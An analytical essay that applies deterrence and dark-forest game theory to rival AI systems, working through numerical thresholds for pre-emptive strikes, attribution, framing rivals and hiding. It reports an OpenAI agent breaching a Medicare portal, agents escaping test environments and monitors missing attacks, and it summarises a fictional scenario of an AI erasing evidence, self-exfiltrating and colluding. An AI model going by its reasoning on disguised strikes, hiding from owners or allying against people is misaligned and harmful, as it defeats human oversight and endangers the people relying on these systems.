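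### How strong an enforcer has to be

Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no ruler live in a war of all against all, and that they escape it by submitting to a sovereign, which he called Leviathan. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, discusses Émile Torres's argument that a colonized galaxy would fall into the same war because nobody could create a Leviathan for interstellar space. The blog adds that social norms and informal hierarchies can keep the peace in small societies without a state. AI rivals on Earth already operate among courts, police and owners who can switch them off, but these may be too weak or too slow.

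By the standard in *Dark Forest Theory*, an enforcer makes waiting better than striking, whatever the rival does, if it destroys attackers with a probability of at least q², where q is the probability that a strike succeeds. At worst, an AI that waits is sure to be attacked, and the attack kills it with probability q. If it strikes first, its rival survives with probability 1 − q and may strike back, so the AI's risk of being killed is (1 − q)q. The difference is q − (1 − q)q, or q². If an enforcer adds at least this much to the attacker's risk, striking is at least as dangerous as waiting in the worst case, and waiting is better if a strike uses even a small amount of resources.

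When q = 0.7, the threshold is 0.49. If investigators have a 0.6 chance of identifying the attacker, and the authorities then have a 0.5 chance of shutting it down for good, the combined chance is 0.30. This is below the threshold, so an AI that was certain of being attacked would still do better to strike.

Few AIs would be that certain, though, and a weak enforcer can still change their minds. If it adds a risk e of destruction, the striking threshold rises to 1 − q + e/q, leaving out other costs:

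| Chance of identifying the attacker | Chance of then shutting it down for good | Added risk | Striking threshold at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | Above 1, so never worth striking |

The enforcer in the third row fails Ou's test but more than doubles the threshold. The one in the second row is just strong enough that striking is no longer risk-dominant when the base threat is 10%.

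These figures slightly overstate the enforcer's effect, because Ou adds its punishment to the attacker's other risks. In reality, the enforcer would punish some attackers that the rival had already destroyed. If the two dangers are independent, the enforcer has to succeed 62% of the time to meet the same standard.

The rivals' backups make the enforcer's job easier. If each rival has eight independent copies, as in the earlier example, q falls to 0.43 and the threshold to about 0.18, which the 0.30 enforcer exceeds. But the attacker has copies too, and the authorities must find them all. The attacker's owner probably knows where they are, unless the attacker has escaped.

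### Whether several witnesses are better than one

Victims may also have allies. Ou proves that each additional ally lowers an attacker's payoff, and that with enough allies, waiting is always better than attacking. If each witness independently had a 10% chance of destroying the attacker, seven witnesses would be enough to pass the threshold at q = 0.7.

Real witnesses would not act independently. They might all rely on one investigation, and each might leave the risky work to the others. Game theorists call the second problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each witness would lose a fifth as much by acting against the attacker as it would gain from seeing the attacker stopped. In the standard solution, each witness acts with the same probability, and at least one acts 96% of the time if there are two witnesses but only 80% of the time if there are very many. Even with many witnesses, then,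 the attacker would still be in serious danger.

Witnesses may also fail to respond because they feel safe. Dam reviews a 2026 model by Che, Huang and Lim with one attacker and two possible victims. The attacker can defeat them one at a time if the bystander thinks it is unlikely enough to be next. A company whose AI does not compete with the attacker might reason this way, as might a government that is glad to see a foreign AI fail.

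### Witnesses the attacker has not found

In space, an attacker also has to worry about civilizations it has never detected. Korhonen argues that a civilization that exterminates a neighbour shows everyone watching how dangerous it is, and they may strike it before it reaches them. He thinks the worst threat may come from other colonies of the attacker's own species, because they want the same kinds of habitat and might also be hit by retaliation for the attack. Other models from an attacking AI's company could be in that position, since a government that did not know which model was responsible might shut them all down.

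Korhonen thinks a much smaller expected loss can deter an attack than Ou does. Drawing on nuclear planning, he estimates that losing between 1% and 10% of everything in expectation can be enough. A 10% loss raises Ou's threshold only from 0.30 to 0.44, as it does with blowback. The two differ mainly because Ou's enforcer has to restrain even an AI that is sure its rival is about to strike, while Korhonen considers an unprovoked attack on a civilization that might become a threat one day.

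*Colder Wars*, an essay on the same problem, concludes the opposite, that mutual deterrence will not work in space and pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Much depends on how confident an attacker can be that nobody is watching.

Dam put that doubt into a mathematical model in September 2026. Of the sixteen treatments he examined, ten assume that everyone who might act is known. Dam's model instead has an open roster, so no agent can be sure it knows about all the others. An agent has found another one nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent's goal is to survive for as many time steps as possible. Agents it has not noticed may attack it, help it or strike the one it has found, and they may do so in response to its choice.

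Suppose that one choice gives the agent m more steps than another, as long as no unseen agent acts. Let n be the number of steps after the first, and a the chance of surviving a step without an attack. In the worst case for the favoured choice, unseen agents attack whoever makes it and would have protected the same agent if it had chosen otherwise. The other choice is then better by almost a(n − 1) steps. If unseen agents act with probability w, the favoured choice brings an expected gain of (1 − w)m and risks an expected loss of almost wa(n − 1). It is sure to remain the better choice only if

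w ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1)).

Dam applies this to the case where striking is easiest to justify, a neighbour that will certainly attack in every later step. The agent survives a peaceful step 90% of the time, its strikes succeed 90% of the time, and the neighbour's attacks succeed 99% of the time. With two later steps, striking gives the agent 2.63 steps on average and doing nothing gives it 1.91. So m is 0.722, a(n − 1) is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445. An even chance that somebody unseen will act is above that threshold, so the case for striking first is not secure even against a known aggressor.

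The threshold is below one half for any choice. Unless the agent knows that a choice will destroy it, that choice gives it more than 1 + a steps, because nobody attacks in the first step and later attacks take a step to have an effect. No choice gives it more than 1 + a + a(n − 1) steps, so the lead m is less than a(n − 1). The threshold is m divided by the sum of m and a larger number, which is always less than one half. For a strike, the threshold also falls as the agent looks further ahead, because outsiders have longer to help or harm it. Against the known aggressor, the threshold is 0.398 with six later steps and 0.039 with two hundred.

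Distance works in the attacker's favour. If no unseen agent is close enough to respond before step D, the agent's choice can change what outsiders do only in the steps after that, and a(n − D) replaces a(n − 1). These are Dam's figures for the known aggressor with six later steps:

| First step in which a response can arrive | Highest chance of outsiders acting at which striking is still sure to be better |
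|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.768 |

An attacker can therefore almost ignore unseen witnesses only if it is far from everyone else. On Earth, the delay before a response comes from investigation and decision-making. If an AI expects to last 20 months and divides that time into seven steps, each step is a little under three months. A response within three months puts the AI in the top row, and a response after 14 months puts it in the bottom row.

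When the chance that an outsider would act is above the threshold, the theorem shows only that some belief about the outsiders would make another choice better than striking. It does not show that striking is wrong, and Dam recommends no course of action. But after a serious strike on Earth, the chance that somebody would act is close to one, so an AI could not justify the strike from facts about its rival alone. It would also have to predict how companies, governments and other AIs would respond, and they seem much more likely to punish an attack than to reward it.

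Collaboration is more robust than striking. When Dam rules out help from unseen agents, the threshold for striking the known aggressor stays near 0.47 for all three horizons he tries, while the threshold for collaborating with a partner known to reciprocate is 0.85.

Unseen agents can also make a strike safer, an effect Dam calls displacement. In his example, a strong attacker that succeeds 99% of the time is waiting to destroy the agent. When the agent strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks first but succeeds only 10% of the time. The strong attacker is then less likely to find the agent alive, so it attacks elsewhere. On average, the agent is alive at the start of 4.87 of the example's seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. This depends on very particular circumstances, so it would be risky and strange for an AI to count on it.

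The presence of many unseen civilizations might make a strike less likely. In *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024), Jebari and Asker argue that if humanity found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many others it had not seen. They infer that something must be keeping these civilizations from attacking, so neither humanity nor the civilization it found should expect the other to strike, and neither would need to strike out of fear. Dam points out that they do not say what prevents the attacks.

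Survival is stronger evidence of peace among old civilizations than among new AIs. Suppose a universe of hunters and a peaceful universe start out equally likely. If only 1% of civilizations would survive among hunters long enough to be seen, seeing one raises the chance that the universe is peaceful to 99%. But if rival AIs have been able to destroy one another for a year, and hunters would have had a 20% chance of attacking visibly in that time, a year without a visible attack raises the chance that the AIs are peaceful from 50% to only 56%.

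### How long it took Australia to find out

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was working on a task about medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it found a way to run commands on a Medicare statistics portal's server without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds some dates from other news reports.

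| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check. | 84 |
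| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute. | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. | 95 |

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patient records. The agent was looking for data and had no rival to destroy, so the case is weak evidence about motives for a strike. But it shows that everyone who would want to know about an AI's intrusion can miss it for a long time.

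The Australian government learned of the breach only because OpenAI, the agent's owner, reported it. OpenAI found the breach only when the Hugging Face break-in led it to review earlier agent runs, and it then took at least another 29 days to send the email. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

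Late punishment deters less because the attacker may be gone before it arrives. For an AI that expects to last only three months, a wait of 92 days reduces the 0.30 risk of punishment to about 0.11, and its striking threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.46. An AI that expects to last 20 months still faces a risk of 0.26 and has a threshold of 0.67. Slow investigators can therefore deter a long-lived AI fairly well, as long as punishment eventually follows. In 2010, Chassang and Padró i Miquel reached a similar result for two armed groups. Dam quotes their finding that the promise of outside intervention, "even delayed", can make peace easier to sustain.

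The calculation assumes that the investigation starts, but a deliberate attacker would have taken more care than the Medicare agent to leave nothing for its owner to find.

### Penalties for owners

Several governments responded to the incidents of 2026. Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. On 16 November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI over it. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. According to Reuters, both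 companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

All of these measures put pressure on companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine might make the provider more careful, but an AI deciding for itself whether to strike would lose nothing. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. This is closer to the shutdown in Ou's formula, but the company could still run the model internally.

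A penalty on the owner stops an AI only if investigators identify the AI, a government acts, the owner shuts the AI down or retrains it, and no copy escapes. If each happens 80% of the time, all four happen only 41% of the time, which is below the 49% threshold. A company that quickly switches off its own misbehaving models, without waiting for a court, would remove one of the least reliable steps.

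Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting. The company that owns an attacking AI usually has the best evidence, and every lawsuit gives it another reason to delay reporting, or not to report at all if the victim hasn't noticed. A government that wants faster reports could punish late disclosure more severely than the incident itself.

Other AIs could detect a strike faster than people, but their reports would help only if people could trust them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which the American government has two rival systems, Agent-4 and Elara-3, test each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence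 from its logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human experts cannot tell for certain which AI to believe.

The president decides the risk is too great and orders Agent-4 shut down. But by then Agent-4 has helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and it later sends more copies to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. In this story, the attacker survives even though the witness is right and the government believes it.

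### Blaming the wrong AI

**Attribution**, or finding out who carried out an attack, gets harder when several AIs might have had a motive. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky modelled this problem, with cyberwarfare in mind, in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, several possible attackers face one defender, who sees an uncertain clue about who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. They found that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because suspicion shifts away from them.

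Suppose two AIs are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and a clue that is right 80% of the time points to the second. The defender should be 80% sure that the second did it. Now suppose everyone knows that the first AI attacks three times as often as the second. With the same clue, the defender should be only 57% sure. If the defender responds only when it is at least 70% sure, the second AI can attack without drawing a response, even when the clue correctly points to it.

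Better detection does not always solve this. Baliga and colleagues showed that deterrence improves when a defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without getting worse at identifying the attackers. But deterrence can weaken when the extra attacks detected are hard to attribute, or when the defender requires too much certainty before responding. For AI companies, a log that reliably links each action to a particular model may therefore be more useful than another alarm. Hugging Face, for example, had alarms but no such log.

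An AI might also attack a hospital, for example, and plant evidence against its rival, hoping that the authorities would shut the rival down. Suppose investigators correctly blame the attacker 60% of the time and the rival 20% of the time, and the authorities shut down whichever AI is blamed half the time. The attacker then has a 10% chance of removing its rival and a 30% chance of being shut down. Framing a rival makes sense only if investigators blame the wrong AI more often than the right one. That could happen if both AIs run on the same base model and leave similar traces, or if the attacker is helping with the investigation.

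### Rivals that join forces against people

Two hostile AIs may have a common enemy in the people who can switch them both off. Some writers on AI safety expect such AIs to set aside their rivalry and take control together. They compare the AIs to colonial powers that hated each other but still exploited the same territories. They argue that the powerful parties can negotiate with one another faster and in more detail than the weaker party can with any of them. Advanced AIs might strengthen a deal by inspecting each other's code, or by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. People could not take part in such a deal unless they knew how to verify an AI's goals.

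The colonial comparison also supports the opposite view. Colonial powers often fought each other, and local peoples who chose their allies well sometimes did better than their neighbours. Similarly, AIs that partly share human goals might side with people against other AIs. An AI that handles one request at a time and keeps no memory of the others also has little chance to plot.

The AI Futures Project scenario includes an alliance of this kind. When the stolen copy of Agent-4 reaches China, the leading Chinese system, Deep-1, evades its developer's monitoring and talks to the copy. The two AIs merge into a single entity made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, spread throughout the developer's research operation so that neither can betray the other. Deep-1 later encourages Chinese experts to doubt the American evidence against Agent-4, and many governments become willing to listen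 to Agent-4's own account. The scenario cannot show how likely such an alliance is, but it illustrates how rivalry between states could keep witnesses from acting together.

An alliance like this would count against the argument for pre-emption, since the two AIs find each other, talk and decide not to fight, but it would not protect the people they deceive. People are the main enforcers, so once they have lost control, the striking threshold in the earlier example falls from 0.73 back to 0.30. Each AI should foresee that its ally will then be more dangerous to it, so the two need a way to bind each other before they act, which the merger provides.

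If they have no such method, one of them may do better by reporting the plot. Suppose each ally would get half of everything if the plot succeeded and nothing if it failed, while an AI that reported it would be sure of getting 0.3 of everything. Joining is better only if the plot has more than a 60% chance of success. If people raise the reward to 0.4, that threshold rises to 80%. The reward works only if the AI believes that people will keep their promise after learning what it had been considering.

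### Why witnesses give an AI more to hide

Witnesses discourage strikes, but Ou shows that more civilizations also strengthen the case for silence, because each one that might find you is another possible attacker. In the running example, discovery by one civilization brings a 7% risk of destruction. If five civilizations each pose that risk independently, the total risk is 30%, and with ten it is 52%. If hiding cuts a system's chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.3, it is worth giving up to about 4% of the system's survival value to hide when there is one possible attacker, and up to 31% when there are ten.

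Chao Yu, whose 2015 paper Dam reviews, revised Liu's rule because of the same danger. A hunter who shoots a child may attract the attention of better hunters, so Yu advises civilizations to hide, avoid contact, and leave alone any others they discover.

On Earth, many of the strangers that both arguments treat as threats would offer an AI some protection. If a commercial AI suddenly stopped working, its customers would notice within minutes and its owner would investigate. People might not notice the loss of an AI that was running in secret. Suppose hiding lowers the chance of anyone identifying the AI's attacker from 0.6 to 0.1. The attacker's added risk then falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its striking threshold from 0.73 to 0.37. Hiding therefore makes the AI harder to find but much safer to attack. A system with an owner and customers who want it to keep running should usually stay visible.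 An escaped copy wouldn't get this protection, because the people who found it would probably delete it.

Even a visible AI may want to hide its strength from witnesses, and if it decides to attack, it has a reason to make the attack look like an accident. Suppose an open strike succeeds 70% of the time and carries the 0.30 risk of punishment, while a quiet one succeeds 50% of the time and carries a risk of 0.05. Suppose also that the rival's own strikes work 70% of the time. The AI would then strike openly only if it put its chance of being attacked above 0.73, but it would strike quietly at anything above 0.57. If it put that chance at 0.65, it would strike quietly but not openly.

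## Three cases worked through with numbers

Copies, blowback and witnesses all affect the same threshold for striking, so any judgement about two particular AIs has to weigh them together. The three cases below do this with illustrative inputs that nobody has measured. Each case sets the base threat π at 0.1. Between equals, striking is then the safer (risk-dominant) choice when r* is below 0.55, and restraint is safer when r* is above it.

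### Two company systems on shared clouds

Two competing companies each run an AI on machines they rent from the same cloud providers. Either AI's strike would succeed with probability q = 0.6, which is roughly an attacker's chance against five independent copies if it destroys each one 90% of the time. Striking would also take 15% of the attacker's survival value. Blowback accounts for 5%, or one month out of action for an AI that expects to last 20 months. Punishment accounts for the other 10%, if investigators have a 0.2 chance of identifying the attacker and its owner then has a 0.5 chance of shutting it down for good. The threshold is

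r* = 1 − 0.6 + 0.15/0.6 = 0.65.

Restraint is the safer choice. If a peaceful rival would strike or wait with equal probability, the overall chance of an attack is 0.55. Waiting then loses 33% of the survival value on average, and striking loses 39%. The margin is small, though, and several single changes would reverse the verdict:

| Change | r* | Striking is risk-dominant below | Safer choice |
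|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.55 | Restraint |
| Strike success falls to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Restraint |
| Strike success rises to 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.55 | Striking |
| No blowback | 0.57 | 0.55 | Restraint |
| No punishment | 0.48 | 0.55 | Striking |
| Base threat rises to 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Restraint |
| Base threat rises to 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 | Striking |

The verdict is most sensitive to strike success. An increase of seven percentage points, to 67%, would make striking the safer choice despite the blowback, and sharing a provider could easily add that much. Changing the verdict through the other inputs would require blowback and punishment together to fall from 15% to below 9%, or the base threat to triple.

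Without punishment, blowback alone is too small to make restraint the safer choice, so the choice depends heavily on whether anyone would identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Even the attacker's owner may miss a lot. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. An AI that could tell which of its plans would go undetected would have little reason to fear its owner, even if the average detection rate looked respectable.

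Fast monitoring could lower q as well as make punishment more likely. Axios also reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a strike takes longer than that, the pause could stop it partway.

### Two escaped systems with many hidden copies

Now suppose that two AIs have escaped from their owners, and each runs many small copies of itself on machines whose owners haven't noticed. This is still hypothetical. According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), AI agents have broken into other systems and out of containment, but none has fully escaped. But in experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a model copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that individual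 agents in its test network often failed, but the group kept going because it had no single point of failure.

Let q be 0.2, which is about what an attacker would have against 15 independent copies at 90% each. Let the strike cost be only 0.05% of the survival value, since nobody protects an escaped AI or is likely to punish its attacker. Then

r* = 1 − 0.2 + 0.0005/0.2 = 0.8025,

or about 0.80. Neither AI should attempt an all-out strike unless it is more than 80% sure that the other is about to attack, and each can work out that the other is in the same position.

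The attacker's own loss from striking does not change this result. With no loss, the threshold would still be 0.80, and with a loss above 4% of the survival value, no amount of fear would justify a strike. The base threat would have to rise above 0.6 before striking became risk-dominant. The chance that a strike succeeds is the only input likely to change the result, and it would have to more than double, to 0.45. That could happen if the copies shared a flaw. Suppose the attacker has a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw that disables every copy at once, and otherwise has to hunt the copies down separately with a 0.2 chance of success. Its overall chance of success is then about 0.47, and striking becomes the safer choice.

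The available evidence on removing a widely distributed AI supports a low q. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options the United States might use alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to hunt the rogue one. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable. By his rough estimate, exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 detonations, and buildings would shield many of the computers inside them.

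Vermeer writes about people fighting an AI, but much of his reasoning also applies to an AI fighting another AI. An escaped system that wrecked the power grid or the internet to destroy its rival would destroy much of what it runs on, so it would lose far more than the 4% loss that is enough to rule out a strike. Sending a program to hunt the rival's copies would do less collateral damage, but Vermeer calls this option speculative.

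Silence suits both AIs. Each is already hiding from people who would delete it, so it gives up little more by also hiding from the other AI.

They might still fight over single machines, as rival malware does. The striking threshold does not apply here, because losing one machine does not threaten either AI's survival. Suppose both run on the same server and each gets half its capacity. One can delete the other and take the whole server, but there is a 20% chance that this alerts the server's owner, who removes both. Deleting the rival then gives the attacker 0.8 of a server on average, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone. If the alert would also lead people to two more of the attacker's machines and it would lose those too, the average falls to 0.4, and the risk of being discovered by people is reason enough to leave the rival alone.

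### A strong system that finds a weak one

When the two sides differ in strength, the threshold needs two success rates. Let the strong AI's strikes succeed with probability q₁ and the weak AI's with probability q₂, and let r be the chance that the weak AI strikes. By the same reasoning as between equals, the strong AI expects to lose rq₂M by waiting and (1 − q₁)q₂M + K by striking. Striking is better when

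rq₂M > (1 − q₁)q₂M + K,

and dividing by q₂M gives the strong AI's threshold:

r* = 1 − q₁ + K/(q₂M).

With q₁ = 0.95, q₂ = 0.05 and K/M = 0.0005, this is 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.06. The base threat alone is 0.1, so the strong AI does better to strike even if it is certain that a peaceful rival would never attack out of fear. The weak AI's threshold is about 0.95. Once it realizes the strong AI is sure to attack, it too should strike first, although it will almost certainly fail.

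The strong AI gains only 0.2% of its survival value, M, by striking. If it waits, it has a 10% chance of being attacked and the attack has a 5% chance of working, so its expected loss is 0.5% of M. If it strikes, it expects to lose 0.25% of M to a return strike and 0.05% to the strike itself. It therefore strikes, but any further penalty above 0.2% of M would make waiting better.

In the formula, this appears where K is divided by q₂, which is small. Each 1% of M in penalties raises the threshold by 20 percentage points here, but by less than two for the company systems.

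A threshold above the base threat makes restraint stable, but when the sides are unequal, comparing a threshold with 0.55 no longer settles whether restraint is also risk-dominant. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, use a more general test. They multiply together what each side would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent, do the same for what each would lose by waiting while the opponent attacks, and compare the two products. In the present model, striking is therefore risk-dominant when the two AIs' thresholds add up to less than 1 + π, or 1.10. Two equals with thresholds of 0.55 are exactly at that limit. The table applies the test, assuming that both sides would lose the same share of M by striking and that the strong AI expects to last 20 months.

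| Strike cost as a share of M | Equivalent time out of action | Strong AI's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7 hours | 0.06 | The strong AI strikes whatever a peaceful rival would do |
| 0.25% | 1.5 days | 0.10 | The base threat alone is just enough to justify a strike |
| 0.5% | 3 days | 0.15 | Restraint is narrowly the safer choice |
| 1% | 6 days | 0.25 | Restraint is clearly the safer choice |
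| 5% | 1 month | 1.05 | No amount of fear justifies a strike |

This fits Ou's simulation, though here the change comes well before 5%. A 1% chance of permanent shutdown would be enough to make restraint the safer choice.

Inequality can even make peace easier. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. They find that very unequal groups can sometimes keep a peace that equal groups could not. The stronger group has little to fear from the weaker one, which gains little by attacking first, so neither has much reason to attack out of fear. The same happens here when the strike cost is 1%. Two equals whose strikes succeed 70% of the time have a threshold of 0.31, so striking is risk-dominant between them, while restraint is safer for the strong and weak AIs. When the cost is only 0.05%, the unequal pair is more dangerous.

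Besides the penalty, the weak AI's easiest protection is being hard to destroy. If it has three independent copies instead of one, and the strong AI destroys each with probability 0.95, q₁ falls to 0.86 and restraint becomes the safer choice even at the lowest strike cost. Better weapons do not help. If the weak AI's strikes succeeded 30% of the time instead of 5%, the strong AI's threshold would fall slightly, to 0.05, because the weak AI would be more dangerous to leave alone and just as easy to destroy. A base threat below 0.06 would make restraint stable, though not yet risk-dominant.

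So far the strong AI strikes only for safety. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that inequality also makes it more tempting to attack a peaceful opponent for gain, so the weaker group must keep enough force to deter such an attack. If the weak AI controls resources that would be worth 2% of M to the strong one, a strike with a 95% chance of success has an expected gain of 1.9% of M. The strong AI would then prefer to accept the base threat only if a strike cost more than about 2.2% of M, instead of 0.25%.

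A 1% chance of punishment seems easy to reach if the weak AI belongs to a company with customers, but perhaps nobody would care if an escaped copy disappeared.

### Mistakes to watch for

Dropping one of the conditions in *Dark Forest Theory* can undo silence or pre-emption, but it does not guarantee peace between rival AIs. Anyone who predicts peace because a premise fails on Earth also has to show how that failure changes q, K or π. For example, messages cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, but signal delay does not appear in the threshold, and a strong AI in the same building as a weak one can still have a threshold of 0.06.

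Hiding from people is also easy to confuse with hiding from rivals. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes researchers' alarm at runaway bots that got onto the internet and, at least once, coordinated with one another there. Agents that evade their owners while exchanging messages with other agents are not silent in the way Liu describes. Anyone who calls an AI hidden without specifying from whom, or who uses the same chance of detection for every observer, has probably made this mistake. The chances differ because an owner can read logs that a rival never sees, while a rival on the same machine may notice a program that the owner has overlooked.

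Treating an AI's copies as independent makes the AI look safer than it is. An argument probably makes this mistake if its estimate of a strike's chance of success shrinks towards zero as copies are added, and it doesn't mention what the copies share. Fifteen copies that run under one account, or have the same exploitable flaw, may protect an AI no better than two or three independent ones.

A penalty can enter the calculation twice, usually because it has two names. Suppose two equals have q = 0.7 and a 10% risk that the authorities will shut down whichever of them attacks. Counted once, that risk gives a threshold of 0.44, so striking is risk-dominant. If an analyst includes the risk in K as punishment and then adds it again as the effect of an enforcer, the threshold is 0.59 and restraint appears safer. An analyst can catch this by listing the event behind each penalty and checking that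 no event appears twice.

A threshold such as 0.8025 is less precise than it looks, because its four decimal places come from dividing guesses. The model also leaves out preventive attacks on a fast-growing rival. It takes each AI's estimate of the danger as given, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The model accounts for outsiders only through K, although, as Dam shows, an outsider the AI has not noticed could reverse the answer.

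A more honest calculation gives each input a range:

| Case | Strike success | Strike cost as a share of M | Range of r* | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two company systems | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5% to 25% | 0.37 to 1.00 | Could be either |
| Two escaped systems | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05% to 1% | 0.70 to 1.00 | Restraint |
| A strong system and a weak one | 0.90 to 0.99 for the strong, 0.02 to 0.10 for the weak | 0.05% to 1% | 0.015 to 0.60 for the strong | Could be either |

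Only the conclusion about the escaped systems holds across its whole range of numbers, and only if their copies don't share a serious weakness.
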